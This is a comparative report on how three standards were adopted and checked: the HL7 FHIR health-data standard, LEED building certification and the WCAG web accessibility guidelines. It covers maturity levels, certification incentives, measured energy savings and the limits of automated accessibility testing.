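The server checks that the app has permission and returns a short text. Simplified, it looks like this:

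```
{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "id": "123",
  "name": [{ "family": "Everywoman", "given": ["Eve"] }],
  "gender": "female",
  "birthDate": "1962-03-20"
}
```

To find her glucose results, the app requests Observation resources that refer to patient 123 and have the code for that test. The programmer doesn't need to know the RIM. Grieve explained in Health Intersections' *Resources For Health* (2011) that he wanted to move the RIM's complexity out of the messages and into the definitions behind them, so that implementers would no longer have to deal with it.

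FHIR's designers also try to keep each resource small. *Standardizing Primary Health Care Referral Data Sets in Nigeria* describes an "80-20 rule" for deciding what goes into the core, which leaves less common needs to extensions that implementers add. The Nigerian project needed extensions because the core Patient resource lacked some items on local referral forms. Its researchers noted that low- and middle-income countries often have nobody at HL7's ballots. Feedback from those ballots may therefore not improve the standard for these countries.

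### Testing and feedback while the standard was changing

At a connectathon, developers meet to test whether their software can exchange data using the current draft. HL7 usually holds one before its working group meetings. David Hay, writing for the software firm Orion Health, describes connectathons as a way to check the drafters' decisions and keep the standard as easy as possible to implement. TCP/IP's developers held similar events, called bake-offs, but HL7 also tied the formal status of each part of the standard to the results.

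The FHIR Maturity Model rates how ready each part of the standard is for use. Grieve introduced it in Health Intersections' *#FHIR Report from the Paris Working Meeting* (2015) because implementers often asked how ready the content was. At the time, several live systems already used the Patient resource, while other parts were much less ready. HL7 now gives each part a level from 0 to 6, and each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

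| Level | Main additional requirements |
|---|---|
| 0 | Publication in the current working version |
| 1 | No warnings when HL7's software builds the specification, and the responsible group considers the part substantially complete |
| 2 | Successful exchange between at least three independently developed systems, using semi-realistic data and most of the part's scope |
| 3 | A formal ballot, and at least ten distinct comments from implementers in at least three organisations, leading to at least one substantive change |
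| 4 | Tests across the part's whole scope, formal publication and use in several prototypes |
| 5 | Two trial-use publications, and use in at least five independent production systems in more than one country |
| 6 | Approval in a final ballot, after which strict rules limit changes |

Level 2 resembles the IETF's rule on independent implementations, but it applies much earlier and requires three systems. Level 3 is more unusual, because a part that receives no comments can't reach it, however good it is. HL7 seems to treat a lack of comments as a sign that too few people have tried the part. Level 3 also requires a substantive change, so a committee can't collect comments and reject them all.

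Committees could meet these requirements without much real testing. In *FMM Levels*, a discussion among FHIR developers, Grenz reported that many working groups applying level 2 counted the three main reference implementations (Grieve's own, HAPI and Spark) as their three systems (Grenz and Grieve, 2016). He objected that most resources needed people trying them "with real data". Software written to store every FHIR resource can handle a new one even if that resource doesn't suit a clinic. On the same day, in *FMM requirements*, Grieve and Moehrke (2016) discussed a connectathon track with two participants, both of whom had helped write the specification. They thought a third participant would usually be an outsider. HL7's *FHIR Maturity Model*, an early description of the levels, also let a committee skip any requirement if it could persuade FHIR's managers that it should not apply.

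HL7 published trial-use releases of FHIR so that people could build real products on them and report problems while the text could still change. It originally called these releases Draft Standards for Trial Use, but implementers were reluctant to build on something called a draft, so HL7 renamed them Standards for Trial Use. HL7 also skipped a version number because implementers wanted Release 3 to be version 3.

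Implementers influenced the technical content as well. Health Data Management's *FHIR rapidly advancing as healthcare data exchange standard* attributes the second trial release, in September 2015, to 18 months of work on changes from implementation partners. Some of these changes came from the Argonaut Project, a group of healthcare providers and software vendors that had been testing FHIR since late 2014. In Release 4, HL7 made the base platform and some of the resources permanent. Health Data Management's *HL7 publishes normative version of FHIR standard* quotes HL7's chief executive as promising backward compatibility for those resources, so vendors could build on them without expecting to rewrite their software.

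Developers also had free code, such as HAPI, an open-source Java library for handling FHIR data, and public test servers from which they could request fictional patients' records. Mckenzie wrote that people came across FHIR on the web and thought "yeah, I can do that", and he found that implementers needed far less help with it than with version 3.

Inferno is a free conformance testing tool from the US government's health-IT office (ONC, also known as ASTP). It connects to a server as an app would, requests records and checks the replies against the certification rules. Vendors can run it during development to find failures before the official test. Inferno arrived after the early connectathons and trial releases, so it can't explain why the first users adopted FHIR, though it probably made certification easier for later ones.

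### Uptake before and after the US rule

A rule ONC published in 2020 required makers of health record systems to offer a FHIR interface by 31 December 2022 to keep their certification. Some uptake came before the rule. The Argonaut Project had started more than five years earlier, and Mckenzie had seen FHIR spread where nobody required it, but this evidence doesn't show how many hospitals would have adopted FHIR without the rule.

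The hospital figures come from national surveys. PatientEngagementHIT's *Patient Data Access Elusive for Nearly Half of Healthcare Consumers* reports that 46% of hospitals let patients see their data through some kind of API-based app in 2018. That share was 70% in both 2019 and 2021. The share using FHIR for this was 55% in 2021 and about two-thirds in 2022. By 2024, 70% of hospitals used FHIR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, and 81% offered apps of any kind, according to ASTP's *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (2025).

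More than half of hospitals used FHIR a year before the deadline, and the share grew more slowly afterwards. Fox's *Most vendors now using APIs to expand EHR functionality, says ONC* reports ONC's finding that record-system makers had offered standards-based interfaces "well before" the deadline. But they had known about the rule since 2020, so a firm that finished two years early may have been preparing for the mandate or may have wanted the standard anyway. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

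Healthcare Innovation's *ONC* reports that over 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024, but only 70% offered patients access through FHIR. Many of the others probably owned software that could provide it. As with federal purchases of OSI products, requiring software to include a feature did not ensure that buyers used it. ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals lagged behind.

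App makers had more choice than record-system vendors because the certification rule did not apply to them. HIT Consultant (2024) reports that 73% of surveyed digital health companies used standards-based interfaces, mainly FHIR, to connect to record systems. It reports FHIR use of 75% among companies that connected to several record systems and 25% among those that connected to one. This difference is consistent with network effects, because a shared interface saves more work when a company connects to more systems. But if the overall rate is 73%, about 96% of the companies connected to several systems, so the 25% may be based on only a few firms. The app makers' choice also depended partly on the rule, which had pushed record-system makers to offer FHIR.

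Evidence from other countries is weaker. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025) reports active use of FHIR for at least a few national purposes in over 70% of countries. HL7 and Firely, a company that sells FHIR software, ran the survey. HL7's *Global Insights on FHIR Adoption, Regulation, and Implementation* (2025) says the respondents were 82 experts in 52 countries, including HL7's own national affiliates, and calls the results primarily qualitative. The 2026 survey had 101 respondents in 63 countries and found continued growth, according to Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability*. A country can count as an active user with only a few projects, so these figures don't show what share of its hospitals use FHIR.

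Some uses of FHIR are still at the planning stage. DataSpring's *Engaging with HL7 FHIR* (2026), a US industry survey, found that 46% of organisations planned to use FHIR for prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment in advance, but only 12% for clinical attachments and other medical documentation.

### Certified systems that still disagree

The best evidence on how certified systems behave comes from a study of CDA documents. D'Amore and colleagues invited 107 health-IT organisations to take part and collected 91 documents from 21 products, 17 of which had federal certification by the end. They inspected one document about a fictional patient from each product by hand, covering seven areas including allergies and medications, and recorded 615 errors and variations. In one document, the code for a drug meant penicillin, but the text next to it read "codeine". The standard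 allowed many of the variations, such as the 12 ways products wrote telephone numbers, all of which a person can read easily but a program has to be written to handle.

D'Amore and colleagues then ran the 21 documents through the validator used in federal certification, which mainly checks structure. Ten passed without errors. They also used a scorecard, written by one of the team, that checks things like whether medical codes are valid. Scores averaged 63%, ranging from 23% to 100%, and did not correlate with the validator's results, which the researchers expected because the two tools check different things. Several vendors told them they had focused more on passing the validator than on whether a receiving system could use the data. The sample consisted of volunteers and vendors that had published their documents, and the researchers expected real patient records to contain more problems.

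FHIR interfaces may not have the same error rate, but they leave room for similar disagreements. *An Ostensive Information Architecture to Enhance Semantic Interoperability for Healthcare Information Systems* points out that implementers can interpret the definition of the same extension differently. US certification requires interfaces to cover a core set of data elements. According to *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations*, capturing these elements is not enough, because other organisations must also be able to retrieve and read them.

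Doctors' experience suggests the benefits have been limited so far. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a national survey, fewer than a third of doctors often received information from other organisations automatically. Even these doctors frequently had trouble finding or using it. The survey covers data received by any route, including CDA documents, so it doesn't show how much of the trouble comes from FHIR.

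### Simplicity, timing and the mandate

FHIR's simplicity probably explains most of its early lead over version 3. Vendors held back from version 3 even when Infoway offered money for it, whereas some developers took up FHIR without being asked. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* similarly describes version 3 as rigorous but hard to apply, and FHIR as an attempt to combine structure with flexibility. Much of the first-hand testimony comes from Grieve and Mckenzie, who both worked on FHIR, but they had also spent years on version 3 and knew its drawbacks well.

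FHIR's simplicity is hard to separate from the three supports, because connectathons and trial releases let its designers find and change difficult parts. Version 3 got much of its help after its design was fixed. HL7 listed several projects to simplify version 3 and CDA, some of which gave programmers an easier interface without changing the messages. Grieve, who had himself worked on lowering the barriers, judged the results "too little, too late". This suggests that tools and feedback help more while designers can still change a standard than when the tools and feedback have to make up for its complexity.

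The free licence probably mattered less. *Towards Interoperability in Clinical Research* notes that FHIR is openly available under a Creative Commons licence, and without free access fewer developers could have found it on the web and tried it. But version 2 and CDA are now free too, and free documents would not have made version 3 easier to program.

FHIR also had better timing. Fewer than 10% of US hospitals had fully electronic records in 2008, so version 3 had few complete systems to connect for much of its life. D'Amore and colleagues reported that 85% of hospitals had certified systems by the time of their study, when FHIR was still new. Even an easier version 3 might therefore have struggled, and FHIR would have had fewer users if it had appeared ten years earlier.

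The US rule is the most likely reason FHIR spread beyond enthusiastic developers to so many ordinary hospitals. A hospital usually gets its interfaces from its record-system vendor, and the rule made nearly every vendor supply a FHIR interface. CDA, despite its complexity, had already spread through American hospitals under a similar requirement. FHIR would probably have overtaken version 3 without the rule, but there is no good evidence that 70% of hospitals would have been using it by 2024.

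## Green buildings: LEED's rating system, tools and certification

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a voluntary standard for buildings that use less energy and water and do less environmental damage. The US Green Building Council (USGBC), a private non-profit organisation, introduced it in 1998. Builders have adopted LEED widely enough to interest people who plan standards for AI, even though its purpose is social and its network effects are weak.

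In 2022 two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held five workshop sessions on what AI standards could learn from other fields, with LEED as one of the case studies. According to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), participants discussed why LEED had succeeded in North America and Europe, but the summary of the session doesn't list the reasons. The report gives two elsewhere. Developers used LEED to show that a building met high sustainability standards, and, according to the session's presenter, efficient buildings save money over time. The report also notes that a private body can update a standard quickly and that governments have required LEED for their own buildings, but it doesn't present either as a reason for LEED's success.

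They do not credit testing, design tools or user feedback. This is only weak evidence that the three don't help adoption, because the account is short and LEED has all of them.

### From registration to certificate

A project team picks the version of LEED for its type of project, such as new construction, existing buildings or schools. It then registers with USGBC, which gives the team access to LEED's tools and lists the project in a public database. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang describe registration in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards* as a declaration that the team intends to certify the building.

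Every project must meet the prerequisites, which include a minimum level of energy performance, but earns no points for them. Credits are optional and earn one or more points each. They range from cheap measures, such as bicycle racks and showers, to expensive ones, such as cleaning up a contaminated site. The certification level depends on the total number of points. In the 2009 version, a building needed 40 points for the basic level (called Certified), 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

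*Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) describes how the LEED review works. The team submits documents for each credit after the design phase and again after construction. Reviewers assess each credit and deny many at first. The team can then send more evidence, appeal or withdraw the credit. Because of these denials, teams often aim for a few points more than they need.

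The reviewers work for a separate organisation that USGBC set up in 2008, now called Green Business Certification Inc. Because USGBC owns the standard, this organisation is less independent than an outside laboratory would be. Its reviewers work mostly from documents and don't normally inspect the finished building.

### How a computer model earns points

Energy performance has usually been worth more points than anything else in LEED. Under the 2009 version for new construction, a team could earn up to 19 points by comparing a computer model of the planned building with a baseline model. The baseline had the same floor area and use, but its walls, windows and equipment followed a reference design from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Both models assumed the same weather, opening hours and office equipment, so the difference between them came from the design.

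If the baseline model of an office predicts energy bills of $200,000 a year and the model of the planned building predicts $150,000, the predicted saving is 25%. A new building had to save at least 10% to meet the prerequisite. It earned its first point at 12% and another for every two percentage points after that, up to 48%. The office would have earned 7 points because it passed the 24% step but not the 26% step.

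To earn an eighth point, the team would have to cut the predicted bill by another $2,000 a year. If that requires a more expensive cooling system, the team may prefer to install bicycle racks, because a point from either counts the same towards Gold.

The reviewer checks whether the team followed the modelling rules and whether the model's inputs match the drawings. Nobody checks the prediction against utility bills, because the building hasn't yet been in use for a year. This is conformance testing of a design, and a team can pass it honestly even if the building later uses far more energy than the model predicted.

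### Tools and feedback

Modelling software is LEED's most important design tool. Two widely used programs, eQUEST and EnergyPlus, are free and have received funding from the US Department of Energy. USGBC provides a scorecard for planning which credits to attempt, calculators for quantities such as water use, and a website where teams fill in forms and upload evidence. It also sells reference guides and runs exams for LEED professionals. For many years, a project earned a point for having a LEED professional on the team.

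These tools haven't made certification simple. Matisoff and colleagues report that projects typically hire a LEED consultant or manager, although many architecture and construction firms now have their own. Rysman and colleagues give fees of $450 to $600 for registration and $2,500 for certification, but they put other costs, excluding construction and materials, at $0.41 to $0.80 per square foot. That is roughly $30,000 for a 50,000-square-foot building. Most of the cost of certifying therefore goes to expertise, and free software reduces that cost only partly.

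USGBC collects feedback through rulings and pilot credits. A team unsure whether its design qualifies for a credit can pay for a ruling before it submits its documents. Some rulings apply only to that project, while USGBC publishes others as precedents that later teams can rely on. Since 2010 it has also offered pilot credits, which are draft requirements. Teams earn points for trying them and commenting on how they worked. USGBC can then revise a credit before adding it to the standard, or drop it.

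New versions of LEED go through public comment and a vote of USGBC's members. The fourth version had six rounds of comment between 2010 and 2013, and USGBC postponed the vote by a year after members asked for more time. Builders can also react to a planned revision by registering early. *Investigating the Trends in the Adoption and Implementation of Sustainable Building Rating* (2023) describes a surge in registrations ahead of expected changes to LEED. Many teams presumably expected the new rules to be harder and wanted to register under the old ones.

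### Why builders adopted it

USGBC announced in 2022 that LEED had reached 100,000 certified projects. At the start of 2020, about 24,500 commercial buildings in the United States were certified, making up roughly 5% of the country's commercial floor area. This is high uptake for a voluntary standard that costs tens of thousands of dollars to follow, but most commercial buildings are not certified.

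Matisoff and colleagues assume that everyone who pays for a certificate expects some marketing benefit from it, because an owner who wanted only lower bills could install the same equipment without seeking certification. *No Evidence LEED Building Certification is saving Primary Energy*, a critical article from the American Physical Society, calls LEED "a brilliant marketing strategy" for combining energy efficiency with the popular appeal of green design. But marketing may not be the only motive. Corbett and Muthulingam (2007), in *Adoption of Voluntary Environmental Standards*, looked at which credits 442 certified buildings had earned and found that neither signalling nor the practical benefits alone could explain the pattern.

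Green ratings seem to raise rents and sale prices. Rysman and colleagues cite earlier research in which offices with a green rating, from LEED or another program, rented for about 3% more per square foot than otherwise identical buildings and sold for about 16% more. Bond and Devine found that rents were about 8.9% higher in LEED-certified apartment buildings. With a 3% premium, a 50,000-square-foot office that rents for $25 a square foot would gain $37,500 a year, enough to cover the $30,000 of certification work in the first year. Construction also costs more, by 0.66% for the lowest level and up to 6.5% for Platinum in one set of estimates that Rysman and colleagues cite. Some of the rent premium may come from qualities the researchers couldn't observe, such as better management.

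The reward can shrink as more buildings certify. Rysman and colleagues studied 6,834 commercial buildings in 625 local markets and found that, after allowing for differences between markets, builders tended to choose a different certification level from the one already common nearby. This is probably because buildings at the same level compete more strongly for tenants. They also cite research in which the benefit of a certificate fell as the number of certified buildings in the neighbourhood rose. In the adoption condition, this would make *e* negative for landlords.

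Many owners of certified buildings don't rent them out, so rents can't explain why they sought certification. Government agencies built 36% of the 5,238 new-construction projects that Matisoff and colleagues studied, for-profit firms 34% and non-profit organisations 20%. Many governments required LEED for their own buildings, often at Silver level or above. In 2010 the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, announced a $5.55 billion plan to save energy. Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, report that the government accepted certificates from LEED or a rival system called Green Globes, but almost all of its buildings used LEED. More than half of the 60 federal renovations in their sample registered in 2012.

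Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required green construction for the city's own buildings. In *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2012), an earlier version of *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), they reported that these rules also increased private adoption of LEED. The city projects may have given local architects and contractors experience with LEED, which would lower *c* for the next client.

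Builders probably adopted LEED mainly for its marketing value and because governments required it, with lower energy bills as a secondary reason. Certification supported the marketing and the requirements by showing tenants and cities which buildings had met the standard. How much the tools and feedback helped is harder to judge. They made the standard easier to follow, but consultants still do much of the work, and there is little evidence of how many builders would have stayed away without the tools and feedback.

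### Do certified buildings use less energy?

In 2006 USGBC hired the New Buildings Institute, a non-profit research group, to compare certified buildings with other US buildings. The institute sought energy data on all 552 buildings then certified under LEED for New Construction and received a full year's data for 121. Their median energy use per square foot was 24% below the mean in a federal survey of commercial buildings. Critics objected that owners of inefficient buildings had less reason to volunteer, and that comparing a median with a mean favoured LEED. In its *FAQ Energy Performance of LEED for New Construction Buildings* (2015), the institute conceded that it couldn't know how the other buildings performed, but added that the volunteers resembled the full group in size, type and region.

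Guy Newsham and two colleagues at Canada's National Research Council made a better comparison with the same data in 2009. According to the US National Academies' summary of their method, the researchers left out laboratories and other buildings with unusual energy needs, which left 100. They paired each with a building of similar use, size, age and climate from the federal survey, then tested the differences statistically. On average, the LEED buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, depending on how strict the matching was, but 28% to 35% of them used more than their match.

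Scofield (2009), in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*, argued that this average was the wrong one because Newsham's team had counted every building equally, whatever its size. Suppose a LEED office of 10,000 square feet uses half as much energy per square foot as its conventional match, while a LEED office of 190,000 square feet uses 5% more than its match. If both matches use the same amount per square foot, the plain average saving is 22.5%. Yet the two LEED offices together use about 2% more energy than the two conventional ones, because the large one has nearly all the floor area.

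Scofield repeated the analysis for the 35 offices in the sample. When he counted each building equally, the LEED offices used 30% less energy than their matches. When he weighted them by floor area, the saving fell to 4%, which was not statistically significant. The 12 LEED offices that used more energy than their matches contained 68% of the floor area.

He also objected to counting only site energy, the energy a building buys. A power station burns about three units of fuel to deliver one unit of electricity, so a building that replaces gas heating with electric heating can lower its site energy while more fuel burns elsewhere. Source energy includes that fuel. The 32 offices with enough data used only 3% less source energy than their matches, again not a significant difference. In a wider analysis of the same data, *Re-evaluation of the NBI LEED Energy Consumption Study* (2009), he found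 that LEED buildings used 10% less site energy but no less source energy.

Weighting by floor area is the right way to measure LEED's effect on national energy use, but counting buildings equally better predicts what one certificate is likely to bring. Scofield's figures are also very uncertain, because a few large offices dominate the weighted average. His result for the 35 offices is compatible with a saving of about a quarter as well as with an increase. The New Buildings Institute also disputed that only small buildings do well. It compared LEED offices with surveyed offices in the same size bands and found that the LEED offices used 21% less energy even in the worst band.

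Later studies had better data but found smaller savings than the first ones. Cities began to require owners of large buildings to report their energy use, so the data no longer came only from owners who volunteered it. *Energy performance of LEED-certified buildings from 2015 Chicago benchmarking data* covers 132 certified properties and reports no saving in source energy for offices, schools or apartment buildings. Data from ten cities for 2016, which included about 550 LEED offices, show savings of 11% in site energy and 7% in both source energy and greenhouse gas emissions. The saving in source energy rises to 10% when the comparison is with newer offices. These differences are statistically significant but well below the 25% to 30% people expected after the first study.

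Clay and colleagues compared the same federal buildings before and after renovation, with similar uncertified buildings as a control group. Certified renovations lowered energy use by 3.0%, with a range from a 12.0% decrease to a 6.0% increase, which is consistent with either no effect or the savings in the ten cities. Clay and colleagues suggest that project teams on a fixed budget gave up some energy efficiency to earn other credits, that energy use may have risen again after certification, and that uncertified federal buildings were also becoming more efficient.

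BuildingGreen's *USGBC Boasts Top Energy Scores for LEED Buildings* reports a much higher figure from USGBC, which found that 195 certified buildings used 47% less energy than the average US building. But the sample included existing buildings, which LEED has generally required to show good energy performance before certification. Their low energy use may therefore be why they could be certified rather than a result of certification.

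Overall, the evidence suggests that certified offices use less energy than others, probably by about a tenth or less. LEED also has other aims. Narayanan and colleagues cite research in which certified buildings caused about half the usual greenhouse gas emissions from water use and from solid waste, which are separate from the emissions from heating, cooling and lighting.

### Models, points and measured performance

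The early models predicted energy use about right on average, but individual buildings varied widely. *Evaluating the energy performance of the first generation of LEED-certified commercial buildings* (Diamond, Opitz and colleagues, 2006) compared the models with energy bills for 18 buildings and found that actual use averaged 1% below the predictions. In the New Buildings Institute's sample, more than half of the buildings differed from the prediction by over 25%, with 30% using much less energy than predicted and 25% using much more.

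Errors of this size make the points unreliable. If the office in the earlier example uses 25% more energy than predicted, its bill is $187,500, only about 6% below the baseline. With that bill, it would have earned no energy points and failed the prerequisite. Longer opening hours might explain some of the extra energy and would raise the baseline too, but nobody recalculates the points. In *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability*, Gabe argues that energy simulations are less precise than the narrow steps between LEED's points. He estimates that about a third of certified buildings are probably misrepresented to the market.

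The causes of the gap are mostly ordinary. The National Academies describe six low-energy buildings that all used more energy than their models had predicted, for reasons a design review can't catch in advance. Occupants plugged in more equipment than the designers had assumed, operators chose different temperature settings, and builders changed details between design and construction.

Newsham's team found that neither a building's certification level nor its number of energy credits was closely related to its measured energy use, and the ten-city data for 2016 show the same for energy points. Clay and colleagues, however, found that among the federal renovations they studied, buildings with an energy score one standard deviation higher used 12.6% less energy. They followed the same buildings over time, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the energy measures from other differences,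 but their sample was small. Energy points may therefore say something about savings, even if buyers can't rely on them to compare two buildings.

Many buildings also earn just enough points for their certification level. Matisoff and colleagues looked at the scores of projects certified under LEED versions 2.0 to 2.2, which had a maximum of 69 points.

| Level | Points needed | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold |
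|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 33 | 66 | 494 |
| Gold | 39 | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum | 52 | 1 | 65 |

They estimated how many buildings would have had each score without the thresholds by removing the scores next to each threshold and fitting a smooth curve to the rest. On their more cautious estimate, about 1,000 more buildings than expected, or 19% of the total, had the lowest or second-lowest score in their level. They also tested for a similar jump at 43 points, where no level begins, and found none. Rysman and colleagues saw the same clustering in 849 commercial buildings under the 2009 version.

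Matisoff and colleagues conclude that the thresholds made about one in five buildings greener, which is probably an overestimate. Their figures also show fewer buildings than expected at every score from 41 to 51, so some teams may have stopped improving their design once they reached Gold. A team one point short will also tend to choose the cheapest credit available, which may save no energy. The clustering shows that owners care about the level, but a building that moves from 38 points to 39 isn't necessarily better for the environment.

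Clustering also makes modelling errors more important. A building with exactly 39 points may not have deserved Gold if its model was slightly too optimistic. Gabe found that losing a single credit would affect many buildings because of this clustering.

### What LEED v5 changes

USGBC released LEED v5 in April 2025 after two rounds of public comment. About half of its points are for reducing carbon emissions. The team for each new building must project its emissions over 25 years, plan how to lower them, install meters and commit to sharing energy data. Platinum now has specific requirements for efficiency and renewable energy, so a team can no longer reach it with points from other areas alone.

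The last change limits the trade-offs that Clay and colleagues described, but only at the highest level. A new building still earns most of its efficiency points before anyone moves in. The data requirement isn't entirely new. USGBC had asked for five years of energy data from certified buildings since the 2009 version, but a decade later it had published neither the data nor a scientific analysis of them.

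LEED for existing buildings already relies on measured energy use, and its record suggests that measurement alone won't close the gap. Most of the certified offices in the ten-city data had this certification, and their total saving in source energy was less than a fifth of what their points implied. The points came from the federal Energy Star score, which adjusts a building's energy use for things like opening hours and the number of workers. Owners report these figures themselves, and overstating them improves the score without saving any energy.

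## Web accessibility: low conformance despite free tools and legal duties

A website is easier to check than a building, because anyone can run free software on it. W3C publishes the main standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Laws in the United States, the European Union and many other places refer to it. But in February 2026 WebAIM, a non-profit group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million leading websites and found WCAG failures on 95.9% of them, according to News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026).

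### Principles, criteria and levels

Ezud's *WCAG 2.2 Explained* lists WCAG's four principles as perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each principle covers a set of success criteria, which a page either meets or fails. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current version, describes the criteria as testable statements that aren't tied to any technology. Separate documents explain how to meet them in HTML and other formats.

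Each criterion has a level. Level A covers the most basic needs, AA adds more criteria, and AAA is the strictest. The levels are cumulative, so a page at AA must also meet the A criteria. Laws usually require AA, which has 55 criteria in version 2.2, counting those at A. A page conforms only if it meets every criterion that applies to it, so a single unlabelled form field makes it fail.

WCAG 2.0 dates from 2008, 2.1 from 2018 and 2.2 from 2023. According to e-Include's *WCAG 2.2 explained*, a page that meets a newer version also meets the older ones, which helps when a contract or law names an old version. ISO and IEC approved version 2.2 as an international standard in October 2025, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*.

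### Contrast: a criterion that software can check

Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires enough contrast between text and its background. The measure is a ratio of relative luminance, which Black Sun Software's *WCAG Color Contrast Requirements* describes as a value that allows for the eye's different sensitivity to red, green and blue. If *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, then:

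contrast ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

*L* = 0.2126 *R* + 0.7152 *G* + 0.0722 *B*

Screens store each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255. To get *R*, *G* and *B*, the tester divides each number by 255, adds 0.055, divides by 1.055 and raises the result to the power 2.4. Very dark values have a simpler rule. White has a luminance of 1 and black 0, so black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1, the highest possible contrast ratio.

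Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against its background. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that larger text with thicker strokes is easier to read at low contrast, so text of at least 18 points, or at least 14 points in bold, needs only 3:1.

Grey text with red, green and blue values of 119 has a luminance of 0.1845. On a white page, its contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48:1, which fails. With all three values at 118, the ratio is 4.54:1, which passes. Hardly anyone could see the difference, but any two testers who use the formula will reach the same verdict. Text over a photograph is harder for software to check because the background changes from one letter to the next.

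### Text alternatives: a criterion that needs judgement

A screen reader is a program that reads a page aloud, mostly for blind people. It can't read a picture, so criterion 1.1.1, at level A, requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", as quoted in UTMB's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*. In HTML, this text usually goes in the image's `alt` attribute.

A shop's website might show a photograph of a red running shoe. Software can report a failure if the image's alt attribute is missing, and can flag the text as suspicious if it contains "image" or a file name. But a simple checker will pass "blue kettle" because it looks like a description. Even "red running shoe" may be wrong if the photograph links to the returns page, because the customer needs to hear where the link goes.

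WebAIM's previous survey (2025) found that 18.5% of images on home pages had no text alternative, and that 13.4% of the images with one had questionable or repetitive text. Nobody knows how many of the remaining descriptions were good.

### The WebAIM Million

WebAIM has surveyed the home pages of leading websites every year since 2019. It loads each page as a browser would, including content that scripts add, and checks it with WAVE, its own testing engine. It counts a problem as an error only if it is very likely to be a WCAG failure at level A or AA. The failure rates below come from *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026), and the error counts come from WebAIM's annual reports.

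| Year | Home pages with a detected failure | Average errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

Six kinds of error made up 96% of those detected in 2026, and the same six have been the most common for years. Low-contrast text was on 83.9% of home pages, images without text alternatives on 53.1%, unlabelled form fields on 51%, empty links on 46.3%, empty buttons on 30.6% and a missing language setting on 13.5%. Low-contrast text has barely declined since 2019, when WebAIM (2019) found it on 85.3% of pages. Text alternatives have improved more since 2019, when 33.6% of images lacked one.

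WebAIM suggests that the 2026 rise comes from more third-party code and more automated or AI-assisted coding, but this is a guess, because it did not measure which pages AI had helped to write. Ott thinks a statistician would treat the rise in the failure rate as normal variation. Chance alone would hardly move the rate by 1.1 points in a sample of a million pages, but changes to the list of sites or the tests could, and WebAIM (2024) reported changes to both that year. The 2026 figures are almost the same as the 2024 figures, so 2025 may have been the unusual year.

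A scan with different software found a similar failure rate. *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) tested 59,400 product pages from online shops with the axe-core engine and found level A or AA failures on 96% of them. Shops do worse than average in WebAIM's data, so the two rates agree less closely than they appear to, but the high failure rate isn't an artifact of WAVE.

### What automated checks can establish

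As in other conformance testing, a correctly detected failure proves that a page doesn't conform, but a page can pass every test and still not conform. A clean scan is especially weak evidence of conformance because the software can't test many of the criteria. The true rate of conformance in 2026 was therefore almost certainly below 4.1%, the share of pages with no detected failure.

The failure rate is a poor guide to how bad the pages are, though, because a page with one faint caption and a page nobody can use both count as failures. In 2025, 23.4% of home pages had five or fewer detected errors. WebAIM also found that over several years the better pages had improved while the worst had deteriorated.

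Estimates of how much the tools detect range from under 20% to nearly 60%, partly because some studies measure the share of accessibility criteria the tools cover, while others measure the share of failures they find. If an audit finds 100 failures across ten criteria, and 60 of them are low-contrast text, a tool that detects only low contrast covers 10% of the criteria but finds 60% of the failures.

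Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, compared six tools with expert judgement. The tools covered at most half of the success criteria and found between 14% and 38% of the actual violations. The tools that found the most violations also raised more false alarms. In 2017 the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with more than 140 deliberate barriers, and the best tool found about 40% of them. This method weights rare and common barriers equally, which lowers the tools' scores.

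Deque, which develops axe-core, reported in 2021 that automated tests had found 57% of the issues in its customers' first audits. It counted every occurrence of an issue, and low contrast made up about 30% of the total. Deque sells testing software and has an interest in a high figure, but counting occurrences is a reasonable way to estimate how much repair work a tool can identify. The share of criteria a tool can test matters more for judging whether a page conforms, because a single undetected failure means the page does not conform.

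### ACT rules and human evaluators

Two tools can also disagree about the same page, because WCAG's criteria are broad and each tool's developer decides how to turn them into tests. In response, W3C published a common format for test rules in 2019, called Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT). Each rule defines which parts of a page it applies to, what must be true of them, and which criterion it relates to. It includes short sample pages that should pass, fail or fall outside the rule.

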